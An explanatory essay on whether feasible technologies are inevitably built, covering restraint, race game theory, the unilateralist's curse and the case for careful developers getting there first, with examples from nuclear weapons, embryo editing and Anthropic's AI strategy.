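# The pursuit of a technology once it is feasible: races, restraint and "getting there first" in biology and AI

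## What it means for a technology to be feasible, pursued and held back

When a powerful technology becomes feasible, somebody usually tries to build it, and people who fear it often build it too, so as not to come second. Physicists faced that choice over the atomic bomb and biologists over genetic engineering; the companies and governments developing artificial intelligence (AI) face it now. The alternative is restraint, which means deciding not to research, build or use a feasible technology, despite what one would gain from it, because it would harm others. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for restraint in a well-known essay of 2000. He saw no workable defence against the most dangerous technologies of the 21st century, and concluded that the only realistic course was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". People have disagreed ever since about whether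 anyone can do that, and whether careful developers should try if less careful ones continue.

### From research to deployment

Work on a technology can stop at several stages. Basic research finds out how some part of nature behaves. A working demonstration shows that someone can produce the effect on purpose, even if only once and at great expense. Development makes the technology reliable and affordable, and deployment gives it to customers, doctors or soldiers. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases that ended at different stages. The physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, never got beyond a plan. Nuclear-powered aircraft reached development before worries about risk and cost ended the work. Weather control was used in the Vietnam era, and Maas credits treaties with ending it.

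Stopping research early is easy because few people have yet committed money or careers to it. But at that stage nobody knows much about the harm it could do, and the research may be dual-use, meaning that the same finding can serve good and bad ends. For example, a study of how a virus spreads between animals can help a weapon maker as much as a vaccine maker.

The term also covers finished technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe two factors that help predict whether states can agree to control such a technology: how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is most likely when the uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not yet integrated into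 either. AI in general is a poor candidate for agreement on both counts.

The stages are also hard to separate in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Before a company releases a new model to customers, it can use the model internally to write the code for its successor. A rule that covers only public release would not cover this internal use.

### Feasible for whom?

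A technology is feasible when someone could build it with known science and with resources that at least one actor has or could soon get. Resources are usually the main constraint. A physics graduate can understand how a fission bomb works but have no enriched uranium to build one. Katzke and Futerman similarly expect that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

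But the resources needed to develop or use a technology usually fall over time. The first human genome took an international consortium more than a decade to sequence, and a hospital laboratory can now sequence one in days. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes how this can happen even to a technology that nobody is working on, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This can make restraint harder, since a halt that needs the consent of two governments in one decade may need the consent of fifty laboratories in the next.

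Feasibility does not guarantee pursuit either. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Maas's explanation is that nobody had noticed the opportunity. He also says that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

### Four ways of doing without

The shuttle and the sawmill are cases of **delay**. Each technology came later than it could have, and nobody had to give anything up for the sake of other people. Delay can be deliberate, but often nobody chooses it.

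A **moratorium** is an agreed halt to a kind of work, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has proposed one of each. Its open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Its statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. A conditional moratorium may never end, and its supporters may disagree about whether they want it to.

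**Lasting restraint** is harder to establish than the other outcomes, because an observer has to show that the technology was feasible, that it would have benefited whoever pursued it, and that concern for others stopped it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a demanding version of this test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have affected that actor directly. This excludes anyone who held back out of fear for their own safety. This report uses a broader sense of restraint that includes such people, provided that the harm would have reached others as well.

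A developer may also **abandon** a technology because it is unprofitable. A company that drops a drug for lack of buyers has not shown restraint, even if it later claims that it did.

These outcomes are easy to confuse, so restraint can be undercounted or overcounted. Maas thinks the historical record makes it look rarer than it was, because dangerous weapons that exist are well remembered while those that nobody built are mostly forgotten, and historians who do come across one tend to assume it could never have worked. But overcounting is just as easy. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development, and he acknowledges that many still need proper investigation. His published examples include the early electric car, but by his own account it lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, which is a matter of taste rather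 than restraint. It can also be hard to tell a long delay from permanent restraint. Maas counts a Japanese ban on firearms that lasted 250 years and must have looked permanent to everyone who lived under it.

### Why people go ahead

Profit is the most obvious motive for pursuing a technology, and coming first often increases it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists benefits that an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) might bring, including new markets, influence over technical standards, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. It defines AGI as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The last two benefits concern security, which can motivate even a government that has no wish to conquer anyone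 but fears that somebody else might. Scientists compete for priority, the credit that goes to whoever publishes a result first. Many are also curious, and some want to relieve suffering. That last motive affects whether holding back is morally right, because restraint can leave patients without a cure they might have had.

Most of these rewards go to the developer, while much of the risk falls on other people. Suppose a laboratory stands to gain $10 million from a product that has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $50 million, five times the gain. Unless some law makes the laboratory pay for the damage, it will see a $10 million profit and go ahead, even if nobody there has bad intentions.

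Benefits also spread beyond the developer. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that comes second still gets a positive payoff because it can adopt what the winner built. In the worst cases, the harm falls on the developer too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats an uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" that would fall on both the state that built it and its rival. Whether the developer also suffers the harm matters a great deal once there are two competitors.

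### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of a race. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

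*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an arms-race version. Building a weapon lowers a side's payoff by 1. A side that alone has the weapon takes 2 from the other, but if both have it, they are in a standoff and neither takes anything. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
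| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back. Mutual building is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

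Now add a danger that does not care who built the weapon. Suppose that any building at all, by one side or by both, brings an expected loss of 2 to each of them. Subtracting 2 from every payoff except those in the top left cell gives this:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

A still does better to build if B builds. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well, because even a victory would leave A at −1. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, and both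 sides prefer holding back.

The two games differ only in whether a side would rather win alone or have nobody build. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would rather win alone. A promise to hold back is therefore worth little, because each side gains by breaking it even when it fully trusts the other, and an agreement needs penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. In an assurance game, each side would rather nobody build, so it will hold back if it knows the other is doing the same, and inspection can provide that knowledge.

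The inspection does not have to be perfect. With the numbers above, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the shared loss rises from 2 to 10, the required confidence drops to 10%. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game, and they rely on this effect when they argue that even patchy verification could sustain a treaty.

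Rivals can still fail to reach the outcome that is better for both. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains. If it considers Chinese success as catastrophic as losing control, it builds despite knowing the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar for profit-seeking AI firms: racing remains an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. One determined competitor can also leave both sides worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an asymmetric game in which only one player would defect whatever the other did, but the other player, knowing this, defects too.

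*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down for safety's sake loses ground. The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries, which is the point in dispute. The LessWrong post adds one. On its assumptions, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold. This threshold is 50% if catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be ninety-nine times as bad.

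Those ratios are the author's judgements, and leaders may not share them. One commenter on the post pointed out that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might put an enormous value on building it soon. Two leaders could thus agree on every technical fact and still be playing different games. Real rivals are also rarely equal, and more elaborate race models allow for a front-runner who prefers to pause while the laggard sprints. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that refrains from racing makes its rival less likely to race.

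There are four broad views on these questions. The most fatalistic is that every important capability that is possible will arrive sooner or later, as long as research continues. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is the purest statement of this view. The second, more practical view is that somebody will build the dangerous technology, so careful people should build it first. Critics of the second view reply that the hurry to be first creates much of the danger that careful people hoped to avoid. The fourth view is that development is not inevitable, because people have turned down feasible and rewarding technologies before and can do so again.

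## The case that what can be built will be built

### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He presents this as a bolder version of the idea that if technology keeps developing on a broad front, people will in the long run gain most of these capabilities.

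The claim is about capabilities, such as flight, not particular machines. Passenger airships are no counterexample, because aeroplanes gave people flight even though airships died out. A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. His claim applies only if effort continues, so it excludes futures in which civilisation collapses for good or a very stable government uses surveillance to keep everything as it is.

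Bostrom explains why short-term choices would not change the final result by comparing research effort to sand poured into a large box. The way you pour determines where piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. In this analogy, a government that cuts funding for one field only delays progress there.

The looser version in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Technological completion conjecture* omits Bostrom's words "important" and "basic", so it covers every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. The slogan that everything possible happens soon also omits the condition that research continues, and it adds a deadline that Bostrom did not give.

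Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides a capability but never do so, for example through permanent restraint, even though research continues elsewhere. Nobody could confirm such a case by observation, because a defender of the conjecture can always reply that the technology will be developed later.

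Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had earlier considered whether all civilisations tend towards the same final state. He contrasted this with a "divergent track hypothesis", in which they end up in one of a few very different states. In his example, which he admits is ludicrous, either of two religions might come to dominate a civilisation and then use drugs and brain implants to make its hold permanent. What the civilisation built after that would depend on which religion had won.

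### From "can" to "ought"

Bostrom's conjecture is a prediction, whereas an older group of writers worried that people tend to treat being able to build something as a reason to build it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies adopt the most efficient method almost automatically, whatever the moral objections. He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible. Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, called it a basic rule of technological civilisation that people will make whatever they can make.

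The systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan gave the idea its best-known wording in the title of a 1968 essay, "The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'". The title reverses a principle usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan complained that planners had begun to adopt whatever was feasible as their goal, when they should have started from what was worth wanting. He thought people could change this habit. Ellul also denied being a fatalist. He wrote that events would follow the course he described only if people gave up their responsibility for them.

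J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, he testified that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was talking about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build one. The design at the time was clumsy, which he thought left room to argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer said nobody could argue with.

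The dates suggest that technical appeal was only part of the reason the hydrogen bomb was built. President Truman ordered work on it to continue in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test and a year before scientists had a good design. The scientists may have needed an elegant idea to win them over, but rivalry with the Soviet Union was enough for the government.

### How competition selects technologies

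Academics mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss theories that give technology too much power over history. The political scientist Allan Dafoe thought the term described something true, and in 2015 he proposed a mechanism based on rivalry, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

Competition between societies spreads technologies much as natural selection spreads traits. Societies adopt different technologies, for reasons that may include religion, politics or taste. Some of those technologies make a society richer or better at war. The societies that have them conquer, outproduce or frighten their neighbours, who either copy the technology or lose their independence. After enough rounds of this, nearly every surviving society has the technology, although people made a choice at every step and some chose to do without it.

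Japan's long restriction of firearms fits this account quite well. It lasted while the country's rulers faced no serious foreign threat. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and within a generation a new government had built a modern army. In a shorter companion chapter on humanity's future, Bostrom describes the same process for economic growth. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He identifies an exception in the "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, which would have no outside competitor to punish it for stopping.

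In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad point out that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, so most leaders must choose how quickly to adopt it. They argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because a state that falls behind is easier to attack or coerce.

Dafoe limits his claim because he thinks that whether technology looks like a force of its own or the product of human choices depends largely on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see people arguing over designs and budgets, while someone who studies several continents over five centuries will see gunpowder, steam engines and railways spreading almost everywhere.

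Competition between groups favours only technologies that help one group against another. A country gains little over its rivals by cloning people, for example, so military and economic competition is a weak reason to expect human cloning. A technology that would destroy its owner as well as the owner's enemies gives no lasting advantage either. But selection acts only after a technology's results appear, so a society can copy a technology and learn too late that doing so was a mistake.

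### Independent discovery

Different people have often arrived at the same invention without knowing of each other, as we would expect if technology follows a path that no individual controls. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts and enough able people to combine them, the invention is more or less bound to follow.

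In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton drew on a collection of 264 cases to argue that multiple discovery, in which scientists independently discover the same thing, is the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries are the exception that needs explaining. He thought many discoveries only appear to be single because a scientist who learns that someone else has published usually drops the work and never reports how close it was to completion.

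This is good evidence that science rarely depends on one person. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray, who was also working on one, could have invented it. A scientist in a busy field who refuses to take a dangerous step can therefore expect somebody else to take it before long.

Lists of discoveries that several people made independently are weak evidence that every possible discovery gets made. They include only what people found, so they leave out anything that everyone missed or avoided. Some discoveries listed as the same were also different. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined the dozen or so men who share the credit for the conservation of energy and concluded that they had not all discovered the same thing. And most of the people on these lists wanted credit for being first and had no reason to hold back, so their behaviour shows what happens when nobody is trying to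 stop.

A thought experiment by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price shows how many discoveries such lists could miss. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, which would make an impressive list of multiple discoveries, but about 368 will have none. Price noted that the numbers of pairs and triplets in Merton's collection are close to this model's predictions.

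With three thousand people, only about 50 apples would remain untouched, and with enough people there would be none. As in the sandbox argument, continued effort eventually leaves nothing behind. But this assumes that people pick at random. An apple that everybody recognises as poisonous will stay untouched however many people are picking, although adding more pickers makes it more likely that one of them will fail to recognise it.

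### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. More recently, He Jiankui needed no one else's agreement to create gene-edited children, though most of his colleagues thought nobody should do so yet.

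Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper, set out the model behind the argument. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for certain. Each actor makes a separate estimate of the project's value. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low, and an actor goes ahead only if its own estimate comes out above zero. Call the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead *p*. The chance that this actor holds back is then 1 − *p*. If there are *N* actors and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

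P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 5%, the results are:

| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

Each actor in the bottom row is exactly as careful as the one in the top row. In the model, everyone also wants what is best for all. A typical estimate can be quite accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further above the truth as a group grows, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to it. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the item.

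A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that an actor ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. In one version of their model, where the typical error is 1 unit, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above about 1. The actors could also pool their information or let one person decide for the group. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, although Bostrom and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt it.

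### Shared judgements and large projects

The 64% figure depends on the twenty actors judging independently, but real actors read the same journals and hire from the same universities. If the twenty are laboratories in four groups, and every laboratory in a group relies on the same risk assessment, there are only four separate judgements, and the chance that anyone goes ahead falls to about 19%. If all twenty rely on one assessment, it falls to 5%.

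But when that one assessment is wrong, all twenty go ahead at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with simulated panels of 14 AI advisers, each of which is right 70% of the time. When the advisers' errors are independent, the panel is visibly split on about 95% of questions, and all 14 are wrong on about one question in twenty million. When the correlation between advisers is 0.5, the panel is visibly split on only about 63% of questions, and all 14 are wrong on about one in 66. Shared judgement therefore reduces the risk that a lone optimist goes ahead, but increases the risk that everyone makes the same mistake and nobody objects.

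Few actors could carry out a project that needs a state's money, factories or territory, which lowers the chance that any of them will. If three states are capable and each has an independent 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Several bodies within a state may also have to agree. If three offices must all approve a harmful project and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that it passes is less than 3%.

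Requiring approval from all three offices also blocks good projects. If each office has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, it passes all three only 34% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example comes from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused.

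States also react to each other, so a fixed, independent 5% chance doesn't describe them well. A state that learns of a rival's programme may start its own, while one that is well ahead may pause, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse determines whether many large projects go ahead in practice. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but he thinks it very unlikely that one city would start over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiation is slow and tedious, but it makes the parties share what they know. Other institutions catch errors later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because many later stages of drug development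 are designed to detect such problems.

Armstrong still expects the curse to matter where such checks are missing. He gives the example of leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were not set up to catch pollution and the product's designer had nobody to correct him. He also expects it to matter for very rare disasters, because there is little data on them and experts' models differ widely. He thinks future AI will be new, under-regulated and open to extreme disasters.

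*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, raises the different objection that people who defied everyone around them have often been right. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Oskar Schindler. It also quotes the 2016 article's admission that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. This is a serious objection to a general rule of deference, but it gives no reason to hope that disapproval alone will keep a technology from being built, since Semmelweis and Thomas Austin both went ahead without general consent.

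### What "eventually" leaves open

The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies to successive years as well as to multiple actors. If there is a constant 5% chance each year that someone will build a technology, the chance that it has been built reaches 64% after twenty years and passes 99% within a century. This is the best argument for the completion conjecture, because even strong resistance will almost certainly fail eventually if it has a small chance of failing every year.

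But the yearly chance need not stay constant. If it starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the total chance that anyone ever builds the technology is only about 53%. A norm that grows stronger with age could lower the yearly chance in this way, while falling equipment costs would raise it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

History does not easily settle the question either. A historian who wanted to know what share of feasible technologies get built would have to count the ones nobody built, and catalogues like Maas's are only a start. *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases in which technology took surprisingly different paths, and argues that there are more workable paths than people naively assume. It also raises the question of whether such cases reveal much about the modern era. Dafoe's mechanism gives a reason to doubt that they do, since a society that trades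 and fights with the whole world has less room to be different.

Even a technology that is certain to arrive may be a long way off. Bostrom asks people who doubt that humans will ever transform their own nature whether they mean within fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand. The answer hardly matters for his purpose, but it is very important to a government deciding what to do this decade. Competition also does not guarantee that a technology will be adopted quickly. *Engines of power*, a later paper by Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, examines how armed forces adopted electricity. It improved their communications, fortifications, transport and weapon controls, but electrical innovations still took many decades to spread through the different branches, partly because armed forces depended on civilian industry and skilled workers.

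Bostrom also accepts that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and culture in place at the time. Suppose that people will eventually have both a way to make vaccines within days and a way to design new pathogens. They will be much safer if the vaccine technology comes ten years before the pathogen technology than if it comes ten years after. So someone convinced that a dangerous technology is coming still has reason to care who builds it and what safeguards exist by then. Many people who hold this view conclude that they should build it themselves.

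## The case for careful developers getting there first

If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, a careful developer who refuses to build it leaves the work to others, who may take fewer precautions. A careful developer who gets ahead has time to make the technology safe before anyone catches up, and can show other developers and lawmakers what good practice looks like. Physicists reasoned partly in this way about the atomic bomb in 1939, and some AI companies do so now.

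### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller were Hungarian physicists who had taken refuge in the United States. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, they persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany could develop an atomic bomb, and to urge him to consider a similar American programme. The immediate requests were small. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Einstein and Szilard wanted Roosevelt to appoint someone to liaise with the physicists and help fund their research. They also warned him that the United States had no good uranium ore.

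Einstein (1939) ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. Neither fact proved that Germany had a bomb programme. But the physicists did not think they could wait for proof, because they thought it would be far worse for Hitler alone to have atomic bombs than for the United States to have them too.

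### Anthropic's race to the top

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and then founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said they expected AI to become extremely important and did not feel that OpenAI's leaders took seriously the need to build it properly.

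Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not think its founders could have achieved much by staying out of the AI industry. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

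Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he explains that Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. He denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

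Good practices also help with hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

One example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to tighten its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within a few months. This suggests that rivals copy one another. However, publishing a policy takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence that they will copy more demanding measures.

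Amodei also wants Anthropic to influence the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois intended to make AI developers more open about their safety work. He now wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, and wants the government to be able to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that even the threat of legislation helps, because one visibly responsible company gives regulators a reason to act against the others.

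Amodei points to what Anthropic has given up as evidence that it is serious about the strategy. The company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine such sacrifices that Amodei listed in a post in October 2026. One involved the company's Mythos-class models, which it had in February but limited to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months.

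These are a chief executive's own accounts of his company, and outsiders cannot easily check what it would have earned otherwise. A company can also delay a release without delaying development, since it can keep working on the next model while customers wait.

### Staying ahead of China

Amodei treats competition with China differently from competition within the United States because no government can impose the same law on both countries. He told ChinaTalk that if the two were level, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep developing AI. The United States would then have to fear both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination. But if it were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

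A country can increase its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time for care, so Amodei prefers export controls that deny China advanced chips. In his January 2026 essay he described the result as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

The US government also wants to win, but has been less interested in using a lead to make time for safety work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Lawfare, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing down for safety, he cited the race with China as a reason not to, replying, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Amodei, who sees a lead partly as time to work on safety, had just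 called for a slower pace, but only as far as the United States could slow without letting China catch up.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. The Lawfare article objects that the space race had an obvious end, when someone planted a flag on the Moon, whereas AI has none. Without one, a leader who fears being overtaken can always find a reason to put off the safety work.

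The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in asking America to both slow down and widen its lead. The two are compatible if export controls slow China more than America slows itself. But the article points out that in Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing country stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

### Embryo editing in the open

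Some people who want to edit human embryos also present themselves as careful pioneers. Lucas Harrington, a biochemist, founded a company called Preventive. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, he describes its mission as finding out whether the newest tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. According to KQED, he says the company will not bring a baby to term until preclinical research shows the technology is safe.

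The argument for getting there first would be that somebody will edit embryos anyway, and that a company working openly is safer than a scientist working in secret, as He Jiankui did. But Undark (2026) describes the worry that a determined company might decide for itself when the technology is ready. Openness would let outsiders see the evidence, but the company would still be judging its own work unless a regulator could refuse permission.

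### When entering lowers the risk

Whether a careful developer should enter a race depends on several factors. Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed some in Time in 2023, including how bad it would be to come second, how much the danger rises when other parties speed up, and how those parties respond.

Take the case where a rival will certainly build the technology. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the rival builds it first, and *s* the chance if the careful developer does. Let *p* be the careful developer's chance of winning, and *d* the danger added by a faster race. If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it enters, the total risk is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r* + *d*. Entering is therefore safer only when

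*p* × (*r* − *s*) > *d*

As an invented example, suppose the careful developer has a 50% chance of winning, the risk is 30% if the rival wins and 10% if the careful developer does, and racing adds 10 percentage points to either risk. Entering the race gives a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 20 points, an average reduction of 10 points, which equals the danger added by racing. The total risk is therefore 30% whether the careful developer enters or not. If the race were any more dangerous, or the careful developer any less likely to win, staying out would be safer.

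In Amodei's "race to the top", a careful company might also make its rivals safer, even if one of them gets there first. If its example cut the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, the total risk after entry would fall to 25%, and entering would be worthwhile.

The calculation covers only risk, so someone who expects the technology to cure diseases might accept a higher total risk. Anyone who fears what a dictatorship would do with the technology can count that among the catastrophes, which raises the risk estimated for the rival.

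### When the rival might not build it

The result changes a great deal if the rival might never have built the technology. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that it would. If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is 20% of 30%, or 6%. If it enters, someone is certain to build the technology. There is an 80% chance that the careful developer builds it alone, at a risk of 10%, and a 20% chance of a race, at a total risk of 30%. Together these come to 14%, more than twice the risk of staying out. If news of the careful developer's project provokes the rival into racing, the risk rises to 30%.

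The next table keeps the chance of winning and each developer's risks unchanged, and assumes that entry does not affect whether the rival builds the technology. It shows how likely the rival must be to build it for entry to reduce the total risk.

| Danger added by racing | Entering is safer if the rival's chance of building exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5 points | 67% |
| 10 points | Entering is never safer |

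So even if racing adds no danger, the case for a careful developer getting there first holds with these numbers only if a rival is more likely than not to build the technology.

Einstein came to see his own decision this way. German scientists never came close to building a bomb, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known they would fail. He could not have known this in 1939, and anyone who joins a race out of fear of a rival faces the same uncertainty. The people most alarmed by the rival are also the most likely to overestimate its chances.

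### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The condition also depends on how much safer the careful developer really is, and developers judge this for themselves. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 30%, when the true figure for both is 20%. Each sees a reason to compete, but because they are equally risky, their race adds 10 points of risk with no safety benefit.

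The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that a developer that enters the field has overrated its own safety. If developers enter whenever they believe they are safer than their rivals, those that overrate themselves most will be the most likely to enter.

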